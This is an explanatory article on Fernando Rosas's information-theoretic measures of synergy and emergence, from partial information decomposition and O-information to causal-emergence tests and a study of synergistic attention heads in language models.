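# Fernando Rosas on emergence, information theory and AI

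## Who is Fernando Rosas, and how does he measure what parts know only together?

Fernando Rosas is a complexity scientist at the University of Sussex. Complexity science is the study of systems, such as brains, flocks and markets, whose many interacting parts produce collective behaviour. He and various co-authors have developed mathematical measures of the information that parts carry only together, and he now applies this mathematics to AI safety.

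Rosas studied music composition (2002), mathematics (2006) and engineering (a doctorate in 2012) at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, according to Orpheus Instituut's *fernando rosas*. He then held postdoctoral posts in Belgium, Taiwan and London. He first researched communication networks, then complexity science and computational neuroscience, before moving fully to AI safety, according to his biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

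Rosas was publishing from Imperial College London in 2019 and from the University of Sussex by September 2025. His biography for the 2026 talk *Formal approaches to emergence* also lists research fellowships at Imperial and Oxford. He is also affiliated with PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a research initiative that brings scientists who study natural intelligence into AI safety. Its site, *Connecting scientists*, now uses the name Principles of Intelligence. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds his project on world models, which its *Safeguarded AI* page still listed as "Active" in August 2026. As of October 2026, his profile on the forum LessWrong lists XOR Labs before his university posts, with no starting date or description of what it does.

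### Entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with a measure of uncertainty called entropy. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers an observer needs to learn its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two independent fair coins have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. An outcome with probability p contributes −p log₂ p to the entropy, so evenly spread probabilities give high entropy.

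Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

If Y is a copy of a fair coin X, the pair has 1 bit of entropy, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For two unrelated fair coins, the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, whereas correlation can miss relationships that do not follow a straight line.

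However, mutual information doesn't distinguish between the different ways several variables can carry information about the same target. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with letters in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. If someone sends an encrypted message in one letter and the key in another, the recipient needs both to read the message. If the sender instead writes the same plain message in both letters, either one is enough. The mutual information between the pair of letters and the message is the same in both cases, because the two letters together carry the whole message.

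### Partial information decomposition

Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition (PID) in 2010 to separate such cases. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, they split the information into four amounts, which they call atoms. Redundancy (Red) is available from either source on its own. Each source may also have unique information (Un₁ and Un₂) that the other lacks, and synergy (Syn) is available only from the two together. The atoms must add up to quantities that Shannon's theory already supplies:

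I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

There are three equations here and four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives

Syn − Red = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y).

Shannon's theory therefore determines the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the size of either. The equations still hold if both rise by half a bit and each unique atom falls by half a bit. To calculate all four atoms, an analyst has to add a rule for one of them, usually redundancy, and the other three follow.

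In some systems the rule hardly matters. Take two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, and let the target Y be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Seeing only the first bit leaves both outputs equally likely, because the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So I(X₁;Y) = 0, and by the same reasoning I(X₂;Y) = 0. Seeing both bits determines the output, so I(X₁,X₂;Y) = 1. If no atom may be negative, redundancy and both unique atoms must be zero, and the entire bit is synergy. The two inputs are also independent of each other, so studying the three variables in pairs would reveal no dependence. Dependence of this kind is usually called a *higher-order interaction*, and *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) uses the same example to show that it can exist without any pairwise dependence.

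The decomposition gets harder to compute as the number of sources grows. With three sources, the first might carry the same information as the second and third do jointly, and every such combination needs its own atom. There are 18 atoms for three sources, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) regard the full calculation as intractable for six or more sources. Researchers studying large systems either decompose small subsets, typically pairs, and aggregate the results, or use a summary number.

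### The O-information

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced such a summary. Their O-information needs no redundancy rule, and it treats all variables alike, with no division into sources and target. For n variables it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)],

where X₋ⱼ means all the variables except Xⱼ. The formula is the difference between two older measures of overall dependence. The first, total correlation, is the sum of the individual entropies minus the joint entropy, and captures how strongly the variables constrain one another. The second, which Rosas and his co-authors call binding entropy, is the part of the joint entropy that is not private to any single variable. When variables are copies of each other, many constraints hold them together and they share little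 randomness, so the difference is positive. A single constraint on a large group produces the reverse.

The XOR triple consists of the two input bits and their output. Its joint entropy is 2 bits, since any two of the variables determine the third. Each variable alone has 1 bit and each pair has 2 bits, so

Ω = (3 − 2) × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 bit.

For three copies of one fair bit, the joint entropy is 1 bit, and so is the entropy of every single variable and every pair:

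Ω = (3 − 2) × 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1 bit.

With three variables, Ω equals redundancy minus synergy, whichever variable is the target. The pattern continues in larger groups, where Ω is n − 2 for n copies of a bit and −(n − 2) for n bits whose only constraint is that the last is the XOR of the others.

The O-information avoids the need for a redundancy rule by measuring only the balance between redundancy and synergy. An XOR triple placed beside three unrelated copies of one coin has an O-information of −1 + 1 = 0, the same as six independent coins. A negative score shows that synergy dominates, but a score near zero is consistent with a lot of both or with neither.

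The first application drew on Rosas's background in music. He and his co-authors analysed about 43,000 four-note chords from Bach's chorales and 80,000 from works by Arcangelo Corelli. In the lecture *Towards a deeper understanding of high-order interdependencies in complex systems*, Rosas interprets synergy in these scores as what lets the voices be locally independent and globally in harmony. Marilyn Gatica, Rosas and colleagues later applied the measure to brain scans of 164 healthy volunteers and found that interactions in the oldest group, aged 60 to 80, tended towards redundancy.

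### Integrated information decomposition

PID has a single target, which is awkward for anything that changes over time. For a system of two parts, an analyst can take the present states of the parts as sources and the joint future state as target. The result shows where information about the future comes from, but not which part it ends up in. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, published in PNAS, therefore decompose both ends. Information is redundant, unique to part 1, unique to part 2 or synergistic in the present, and it falls into one of the same four categories in the future. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) is the resulting set of 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. The authors group them into six modes:

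| Present ↓ / Future → | Redundant | Unique to part 1 | Unique to part 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Redundant** | storage | erasure | erasure | upward causation |
| **Unique to part 1** | copy | storage | transfer | upward causation |
| **Unique to part 2** | copy | transfer | storage | upward causation |
| **Synergistic** | downward causation | downward causation | downward causation | storage |

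Three two-bit systems show how to read the table. In each, the present values of the bits are independent fair coin flips.

In one system, part 2 copies part 1's current value, while a coin flip decides part 1's next value. All the surviving information was unique to part 1 and becomes unique to part 2 (Un₁→Un₂), which is transfer in the everyday sense.

In another, the next value of part 1 is the XOR of both present values, and part 2 gets the fresh coin flip. Neither part alone contains the XOR before the step, but part 1 contains it by itself afterwards (Syn→Un₁). Mediano and Rosas call this downward causation because a collective property determines the future of an individual part.

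The remaining system picks its next pair of bits at random from the pairs with the same parity as the current one, so matching bits follow matching bits and differing bits follow differing bits. Each part on its own looks like noise over time. Together, the two parts preserve exactly one bit of information, their parity, which is synergistic both before and after the step (Syn→Syn).

An older measure of integration takes the information the whole system carries about its future and subtracts the information each part carries about its own future. It equals 1 bit for all three systems, so it cannot distinguish them. Transfer entropy, a standard measure of how much one part's past improves the prediction of another part, is zero for the parity-preserving system. The usual measure of storage in a single part is also zero for that system, so both measures miss the only structure it has.

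The distinctions also matter in real data. Across 1,053 multivariate time series from biology, physics, social science and simulation, Mediano and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between transfer entropy and the standard storage measure. Both measures include the copy atom Un₁→Red, in which information from part 1 becomes available in both parts. When the researchers removed its influence, the average correlation fell to −0.001, so the original correlation does not show that systems which transmit more information also store more. In recordings from 40 healthy people, they also found that the well-known influence of breathing on heart rate consisted mostly of the Syn→Un atom, and that genuine transfer did not differ significantly between the two directions.

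The table uses the word "causation", but ΦID works from observed probabilities. Riedl and Rosas warn that decomposing observational data does not by itself justify a causal reading, which requires intervening on the system. Rosas's tests for causal emergence build on the same atoms.

### The dispute over redundancy

ΦID has 15 equations for its 16 atoms, so, like PID, it has too few equations and needs an added rule. The main objection to the whole approach is that the field hasn't accepted any such rule. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals since 2010 and report no consensus.

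Rosas and his co-authors most often use the minimum-mutual-information (MMI) rule, which Adam Barrett introduced for Gaussian variables, those that follow bell-shaped distributions. Under MMI, redundancy is the smaller of the two amounts that the sources carry individually:

Red = min{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }

The rule is easy to compute, and for two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target it agrees with several competing rules. Its weakness is that it compares only the amounts of information, not their content. The standard demonstration is the two-bit copy, in which the sources are independent fair coins and the target is the pair of source bits, Y = (X₁,X₂). Each source carries 1 bit about the target, and together they carry 2. MMI sets redundancy to min{1, 1} = 1, which leaves nothing unique to either source and forces synergy to be 2 − 1 = 1. Yet each source reveals a different bit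 of the target, so most people would expect one unique bit from each and no redundancy or synergy.

| System and rule | Redundancy | Unique to X₁ | Unique to X₂ | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, MMI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-bit copy, MMI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-bit copy, zero redundancy for independent sources | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows for the two-bit copy satisfy the three equations, and the O-information is zero in either case. Two unconnected parts that each keep their present state also form a two-bit copy, with their joint future as the target, so MMI would assign them one bit of synergy although they never interact. Because the equations tie synergy to redundancy, MMI sets synergy as high as possible when it sets redundancy as high as non-negative atoms allow. A positive synergy score under MMI is therefore weaker evidence of interaction than it appears, unless redundancy is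 small.

There is also a case for giving the two-bit copy some redundancy. If the four values of the target are relabelled A, B, C and D, one can't tell from the probabilities that the target was a pair. Seeing that the first bit is 0 rules out C and D, and seeing that the second bit is 0 rules out B and D. Either observation rules out D, so the sources have something in common. Abdullah Makkeh and colleagues built a redundancy measure on such shared exclusions, and *Decomposing past and future* extends it to ΦID and applies it to the activity of cultured rat neurons. Of the 19 measures in the review by Liardi and colleagues, 13 give the two-bit copy zero redundancy.

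The disagreement persists partly because intuitions about redundancy contradict one another. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, by which the information about a pair equals the information about one member plus the information about the other once the first is known. If redundancy obeyed the same rule, the two-bit copy would have two different redundancies, depending on which part of the target was considered first. Its target can be written as X₁ together with the parity of the two bits. With parity first, neither source alone carries any information about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once the parity is known, however, each bit determines the other, so both sources carry the remaining bit and the total is 1. With X₁ first, the second source carries no information about it, and once X₁ is known the first source adds nothing about parity, so the total is 0. Liardi and his co-authors use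 this argument to prove that no measure can combine the chain rule with Williams and Beer's basic axioms. With three or more sources, two of those axioms also rule out any measure that combines zero redundancy in the two-bit copy, indifference to relabelling and non-negative atoms.

Each alternative to MMI has its own drawback. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues define unique information by asking whether one source would help a decision-maker in a way the other could not. Their measure gives the two-bit copy no redundancy, as intuition suggests, but it works only for two sources. Robin Ince's measure does the same for the two-bit copy and accepts any number of sources, but its atoms can be negative, which one can interpret as misinformation.

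Rosas published his own proposal with Pedro Mediano, Borzoo Rassouli and Barrett in 2020. It begins with synergy and draws on data privacy research, where researchers ask whether they can release something useful about a dataset without revealing any individual entry. The proposal defines synergy as the most information about the target that a signal can disclose while remaining independent of each individual source. Riedl and Rosas work through the AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both input bits are 1. The output has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The best permissible signal is the parity of the inputs, which reveals neither bit. If the inputs differ, the output is 0, and if they match, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average, half a bit of uncertainty remains, so the synergy is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. MMI gives a synergy of 0.5 bits for the same gate.

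This definition has a concrete meaning that MMI lacks, but it still conflicts with the common intuition about the two-bit copy. Parity is independent of each source there too, and it carries 1 bit about the target, so the synergy is again 1 bit. The justification is different, because someone could publish the parity of two secret bits without revealing either of them. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of sources, so studies with many components still have to rely on pairs or summaries.

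Rosas and his co-authors do not claim that any one rule is correct. In the PNAS article they compare choosing a redundancy function to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, the assumption an analyst starts with before seeing data. In their view, researchers should choose a function that suits the problem and then check whether their findings hold under a different one. They did this with the 1,053 time series, computing a corrected measure of integration under both MMI and Ince's rule. The two versions ranked the systems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95.

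That policy is sensible, but the comparison with Bayesian priors makes PID look somewhat better than it is. In many Bayesian problems, the prior matters less as data accumulate, but more data would not settle the two-bit copy, because every probability in it is already known. If the choice should depend on the problem, MMI is also a questionable default for systems that change over time. In their review, Liardi, Mediano and colleagues suggest that one could expect independent sources in such studies to provide only unique information, a condition that MMI does not meet.

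In their reporting guidelines, Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to test their software on the copy, XOR and AND examples, and to repeat the analysis with a second measure from a different family, "able to disagree with the first". By that standard, Williams and Beer's original measure would be a poor check on MMI, because it also gives a full bit of redundancy for the two-bit copy.

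## When does a whole have causal powers that its parts lack?

Researchers call a feature of a system emergent when it seems to do something that the system's parts do not. Rosas and his co-authors have formalised this idea in two ways. The first defines emergence by synergy, meaning that the whole carries information about the future that no part has alone. The second defines it by self-contained levels, where a coarse description of the system can be used to predict how that description will change, without the detail beneath it. A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. In the abstract for his talk *Towards a non-reductionist science and a scientific understanding of emergence*, Rosas (2025) calls the two approaches "distinct but complementary" and argues for a pragmatic pluralism about emergence.

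### Emergence as synergy over time

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) starts with a macroscopic variable V that depends only on the present state of the parts. If an observer knows the exact state of every part, V adds nothing to any prediction, so the definition compares V with the parts one at a time. V is causally emergent if it has information about the system's future that no individual part has. A stricter version compares V with every group of up to k parts.

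The authors use the comparison with single parts to answer an old complaint about emergence, that a property can't both depend entirely on the parts and have causal power of its own. In their theory, the property depends on the parts at a single moment, while its causal power lies in predicting later moments. This removes the contradiction but makes the claim more modest than the phrase "causal power" suggests. A reductionist who thinks all the parts together explain everything could accept every theorem in the paper.

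The theory distinguishes two kinds of causal emergence. In *downward causation*, V has unique information about the future of a particular part. In *causal decoupling*, V has unique information about its own future that no part contains, now or later. Rosas and his co-authors prove that a system has at least one causally emergent variable exactly when its parts carry synergistic information about their joint future.

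Calculating unique information is impractical for large systems, so the paper offers a simpler test. Writing V′ for the next value of V, and X₁ to Xₙ for the parts,

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;V′).

The first term measures how well V predicts its own next value, and the sum adds up how well each part alone predicts that value. Subtracting the sum removes, at least once, any information that a single part could have supplied. A positive Ψ is therefore sufficient for causal emergence, because no part alone could have supplied what is left. It isn't necessary, because information shared by five parts is subtracted five times.

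Suppose V is the parity of a string of random bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. At each step, the parity stays the same with probability 0.9, and the bits are otherwise random. Knowing the present parity leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next one, so I(V;V′) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A single bit gives no information about the parity, so every term in the sum is zero and Ψ ≈ 0.53 bits.

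Two companion measures help to identify the kind of emergence:

Δ = maxⱼ [I(V;Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ′)]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V;Xⱼ′)

A positive Δ is sufficient for downward causation. A positive Ψ with Γ = 0 is sufficient for causal decoupling, and the persistent parity meets this condition because it doesn't predict any individual bit. In the earlier example of downward causation, where one bit becomes the XOR of both, Δ is 1 bit but Ψ is 0, because a coin flip sets the other bit and makes the next parity random.

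A positive Ψ does not require the parts to interact. Ψ is 1 bit for two coins lying untouched on a table (a two-bit copy), because their parity persists. This example limits the authors' claim that the test works for any PID that satisfies a few basic properties, one of which is that summarising the target can't increase synergy. If a PID assigns the two-bit copy no redundancy and has no negative atoms, the coins have no synergy about their joint future but 1 bit about their parity, which violates that property. For researchers who prefer such a PID, a positive Ψ does not establish emergence.

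### What the test finds, and what it misses

Rosas and his co-authors tried the test on three systems. The first was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Some patterns of cells, called particles, hold together over time. The researchers set up collisions between two particles on a 15-by-15 grid, varied their types and positions, and ran the rule for 1,000 steps. V recorded which types of particle were present. Ψ was 0.58. Γ was 0.009, compared with 0.99 for V's information about its own future. This suggests that the particles follow rules of their own that individual cells barely reflect, although strict decoupling requires Γ to be exactly zero.

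The second was a simulation of ten bird-like agents that fly towards the centre of the flock, align with their neighbours and avoid collisions. V was the flock's centre of mass. Ψ was positive at intermediate levels of avoidance, when flocks form and break up. It was negative with no avoidance, when the agents circled rigidly. The centre was then highly predictable, but so many agents carried the same information about it that the sum exceeded the first term.

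The third used recordings from 64 electrodes on the surface of a macaque's brain during a reaching task. The wrist's actual position is not a function of the recorded activity, so the researchers trained a decoder to predict the position from the electrode signals and used the decoder's output as V. Over 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049, and Ψ stayed positive for intervals up to about 0.2 seconds. The researchers call this analysis a proof of concept.

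The test can miss emergence. For example, suppose three parts each hold a private random bit and a copy of one shared bit. The shared bit and the parity of the private bits persist over time, but the private bits are otherwise random. Let V be the shared bit and the parity. V predicts both of its bits, so the first term is 2. Each part predicts the shared bit, so the sum counts it three times and Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1, even though the parity is 1 bit of information that no part has alone.

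Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this over-subtraction. Their first correction adds back n − 1 times the information that all n parts share. In the three-part example, this adds 2 × 1 bits and gives the right answer, +1. Further corrections deal with information shared by smaller groups. The team reran the flock simulations and also analysed six recordings of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a shallow tank:

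| System | Ψ | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flock, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Flock, intermediate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Flock, high avoidance | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
| Fish schools | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The uncorrected test finds no emergence in the fish, even though they visibly school. However, the correction needs a redundancy rule, which the original test was designed to avoid. Sas and her co-authors use MMI. Under that rule, applying every correction reduces the formula to V's information about its own future minus that of the best single part. An average such as the centre of mass can easily pass this test, because averaging cancels individual noise even when the parts don't interact. The rigid flock scored highest after all the corrections, but Sas and her co-authors say this result needs more exploration before anyone draws a strict conclusion.

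The tests also require a V. Researchers can propose one or, as Riedl and Rosas note, learn it from data by using Ψ as a training objective. McSharry, Kaplanis, Rosas and Mediano introduced this method in 2024. However, the learned V may be a variable like the coins' parity, which scores well without any interaction.

### Emergence as a self-contained level

A computer script that calculates c = a + b gives the same answer regardless of what individual electrons in the chip are doing. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when natural systems have levels that are similarly independent of lower-level details.

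Rosas and his colleagues use computational mechanics, which the physicist Jim Crutchfield pioneered. Its central object is the ε-machine, the smallest model that predicts a process as well as the entire past does. To build one, an analyst groups together all histories that imply the same probabilities for the future. Each group is called a *causal state*, and the ε-machine consists of these states and the probabilities of moving between them. A repeatedly tossed fair coin has one causal state, because no history helps to predict the next toss.

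Now take a detailed process X and a coarse description Z, such as the positions of gas molecules and the number of them in one half of a box. The ε-machine of Z groups the histories of Z. The authors add a υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which groups the histories of X according to what they imply for the future of Z. They then define three kinds of closure:

- **Informational closure:** the history of X predicts the future of Z no better than the history of Z does.
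- **Causal closure:** the ε-machine and υ-machine of Z have matching states, so every detail that matters to the future of Z is visible in Z.
- **Computational closure:** the causal states of Z are groupings of the causal states of X, so the machine for Z is a simplified version of the machine for X.

The paper proves that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If Z depends only on the present state of X, either one also implies computational closure.

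A computationally closed process need not be informationally closed. Suppose a system X has states 1 to 4, where states 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Let Z record only whether X is in the pair {1,2} or the pair {3,4}. If X starts in a random state, Z looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Its ε-machine therefore has a single state, which groups all the causal states of X together, so Z is computationally closed. But the exact state of X determines the next value of Z, so Z is not informationally closed.

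A chain with three states, *a*, *b* and *c*, shows what a self-contained level requires. Suppose Z merges *a* and *b*. If the system moves to *c* with probability 0.2 from either state, knowing which of the two it is in doesn't help an observer predict Z. How often the system moves between *a* and *b* doesn't matter. If the probability is 0.2 from *a* but 0.6 from *b*, knowing the state does help, so the merged description is not self-contained. The authors point out that most coarse descriptions fail tests of this kind.

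One of the paper's examples is the Ehrenfest model of gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are in which chamber, so the count is self-contained. With 40 molecules, there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) detailed states but only 41 possible counts. One can simulate or control the count exactly without tracking individual molecules.

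A level can have either self-containment or synergy without the other. If one part of a system is unaffected by all the others, that part is a self-contained level, but its Ψ cannot be positive because calculating Ψ subtracts the part's prediction of its own future. Conversely, suppose the parity of three random bits persists with probability 0.9 when the first bit is 0 and 0.6 when it is 1. No single bit predicts the next parity, and Ψ is about 0.19 bits. The parity is not self-contained, however, because the first bit determines how reliably the current parity predicts the next. Rosas suggested to Quanta Magazine, in *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges*, that living organisms might benefit from such "leaky" emergence, since a small detail, such as a single mutation, sometimes matters to the whole.

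### Does predicting the future amount to causing it?

The most basic objection to both accounts is that one variable can predict another without causing it. Suppose a hidden signal sets the parity of a string of bits at every step, and the signal persists with probability 0.9. The data look exactly like those in the earlier parity example, and Ψ is again 0.53 bits. But if an experimenter changed the parity, the next parity would be unaffected, because the hidden signal determines it.

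Rosas and his co-authors anticipated this in their 2020 paper, where they say that causality in observational data should be understood in Clive Granger's sense, as predictive ability. Their formulas accept any probabilities, including ones from experiments that intervene on the system. Observation and intervention give similar results when researchers have measured every relevant variable. The 2024 paper attaches a similar condition to causal closure.

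The reply works better for some of their evidence than for the rest. In the Game of Life, the researchers chose the starting configurations and simulated every cell, so no hidden signal can explain the result. The macaque recordings cover 64 sites on one side of a brain, with no intervention, so they support only a claim about prediction. Other researchers have since added interventions to the decomposition. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) sets a system's present state at random and then splits the resulting information into unique and synergistic causal contributions.

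The physicist Chris Adami objects to the idea that a large scale can drive a small one. "The macroscale is just degrees of freedom that you've invented", he told Quanta Magazine. His objection applies mostly to the name "downward causation", because the mathematical definition only requires V to predict a part better than any single part does.

### Do the results depend on how one describes the system?

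In the synergy account, whether a whole has causal powers that its parts lack depends on how it is divided into parts. Two bits with a persistent parity can equally be described by the first bit and the parity. The parity is then one of the parts, so its prediction is subtracted and Ψ falls from 0.53 to 0. Rosas and his colleagues accept that emergence in their theory is always relative to a particular division. They suggest that synergy under every reasonable division might be a stronger kind of emergence. This matters in practice in neuroscience, because an electrode often picks up a mixture of sources and may not correspond to a natural part of the brain.

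Ψ also depends on the choice of V. In the three-part example, Ψ is −1 when V includes the shared bit and +1 when V is the parity alone. The theorem linking emergence to synergy avoids this problem because it concerns whether any emergent V exists, but it requires the harder calculation.

Closure compares a coarse description of a system with the system's complete state, so it does not depend on how that state is labelled or divided into parts. It still depends on which details the complete state includes.

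### Rival accounts

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed an earlier theory of causal emergence in 2013. It uses *effective information*, which is the mutual information between a system's present and next states when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely. A coarse description is causally emergent if it has more effective information than the detailed one. Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, and once in the fourth, it stays there. Effective information is about 0.81 bits for the four states. Merging the first three into one state raises it to 1 bit, because this removes the randomness among them.

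Rosas and his colleagues object that this method can count transitions that the system never makes. If the example starts in one of the first three states, it never reaches the fourth, so the merged variable never changes and carries no information about what the system does. They add that the method requires exact transition probabilities, which are rarely known. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, raises a similar concern about states that never appear in the data.

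Hoel argues for intervention because observation alone can miss causes. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *I Figured Out How to Engineer Emergence* (2025), he describes a system that never leaves one state. An observer would conclude that only this state leads to itself, but an experimenter who moved the system elsewhere could find another state that also leads there. Hoel and Renzo Comolatti have also tested 12 measures of causation from the literature and found that some systems show causal emergence under every one. The disagreement is partly that Hoel wants to know what a system would do from any state, while Ψ usually measures what it does in the states it visits.

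The same system can therefore be emergent under one theory and not under another. For two bits whose parity persists with probability 0.9, effective information is 0.53 bits for both the detailed states and the parity. The parity is not emergent under the 2013 theory, which requires an increase, whereas Ψ is positive and the parity is self-contained. Abel Jansma and Hoel revised the theory in *Engineering Emergence* (2025). The new version scores each level partly by its determinism, which measures from 0 to 1 how concentrated the probabilities of the next state are. Determinism is 0.27 for the detailed states and 0.53 for the parity, so the parity is emergent under the revised theory.

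Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth's *dynamical independence* is much closer to Rosas's second account. It treats a macroscopic process as emergent if microscopic details don't improve predictions of its future, a condition called informational closure. Barnett and Seth published an early version with Adam Barrett in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), and Seth co-authored both of Rosas's main papers on emergence. Rosas and his colleagues present their 2024 framework as an extension of dynamical independence that fixes one of its weaknesses. Pure noise meets the original criterion because microscopic details don't help predict it. Comparing ε-machines identifies these cases, since the ε-machine for noise has only one state.

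Both approaches have been easier to define than to apply. According to *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024), researchers had used dynamical independence only on linear systems. Rosas and his co-authors say that large ε-machines are hard to estimate from data. Every case in *Software in the natural world* is a mathematical model whose rules they already knew.

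## Do language models and groups of AI agents show synergy, and does it matter?

Rosas and his co-authors linked synergy to learning in artificial neural networks before studying language models. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024), Proca, Rosas and colleagues found that synergy increased as small networks learned more varied tasks. A 2022 study of the human brain, led by Andrea Luppi and co-authored by Rosas and Mediano, found that redundancy dominates the regions for sensation and movement, while synergy is highest in regions linked to complex thought.

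### A synergistic core

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, including Rosas and Mediano, looked for a similar layout in large language models. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which combine information from earlier tokens. The researchers treated these heads as the parts of the system.

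The researchers gave each model 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections and simple arithmetic to dialogues that show empathy, and had it generate 100 tokens in reply to each. At each token, a head outputs a vector (a list of numbers). The researchers recorded only the vector's magnitude, which gave them a series of 100 values per head for each prompt. They then applied ΦID to every pair of heads, with the pair's magnitudes at one token as sources and those at the next token as targets. They used the Syn→Syn atom as the measure of the pair's synergy and the Red→Red atom as the measure of its redundancy.

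The researchers measured each head's synergy by averaging the synergy of all the pairs that include it, and they measured its redundancy the same way. They then ranked the heads from lowest to highest on each measure and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 100 heads, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70. The score is relative, so some heads will come out as synergistic even if the model has little synergy anywhere.

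In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, the middle layers had the highest average scores, and the early and late layers had the lowest. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern when the researchers treated its "experts" (subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens) as the parts. They call the middle layers a *synergistic core*. In Pythia-1B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, the pattern is absent from the earliest snapshots and forms gradually, so it does not come from the architecture alone.

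### Damaging and training the core

To see whether the core affects behaviour, the researchers switched off heads in order, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching off heads in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of the top 25% of synergistic heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

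They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, in three ways, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half, or a random half. Updating the synergistic half gave the best results on MATH when they used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Over five runs of each method, Hedges' g was about 1.4 against random heads and about 5.0 against redundant heads.

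Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for having few observations. Here the standard deviation measures how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same method. A large g therefore means that the methods differ consistently, but the difference may be small. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, a gap of 1.1 points would give a g of about 5. With five runs per group, a g of 1.4 corresponds to p ≈ 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, so the advantage over random heads only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

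With supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the three methods' results did not differ significantly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the network, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which depends on the core. That may be right, but the two experiments also used different training data, and both used a single model.

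### Is synergy what makes these heads important?

The high-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers, and none of the comparisons matches heads by layer. The results could therefore mean that middle layers matter for mathematics for some reason unrelated to synergy. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would show whether synergy matters apart from layer.

Other researchers have removed some middle layers with little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies may have used tasks that require little integration of information. Their own results on MATH fit this reply, but the team did not directly compare tasks that need more integration with tasks that need less.

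The synergy scores also depend on a redundancy rule. The study's methods section names Williams and Beer's original rule, whereas Riedl and Rosas report that it used MMI. Both rules give the two-bit copy a full bit of synergy, and in ΦID the problem can be worse. Suppose the magnitudes of two heads are completely independent of each other, but each predicts its own next value, with a bits of information for one head and b bits for the other, where a is the smaller. Solving the ΦID equations under MMI gives

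Red→Red = 0 and Syn→Syn = 2a.

Negative values elsewhere in the table keep the total at a + b. Two unrelated heads can therefore look highly synergistic just because their magnitudes change slowly. The comparison with untrained networks doesn't rule this out, since training could change how slowly magnitudes vary in different layers. A better check would shift one head's series in time relative to the other's, which destroys any real joint behaviour but leaves this artefact in place. Riedl and Rosas say in their own guidelines that rankings of this kind need a null model, meaning a comparison with data that lacks the effect of interest.

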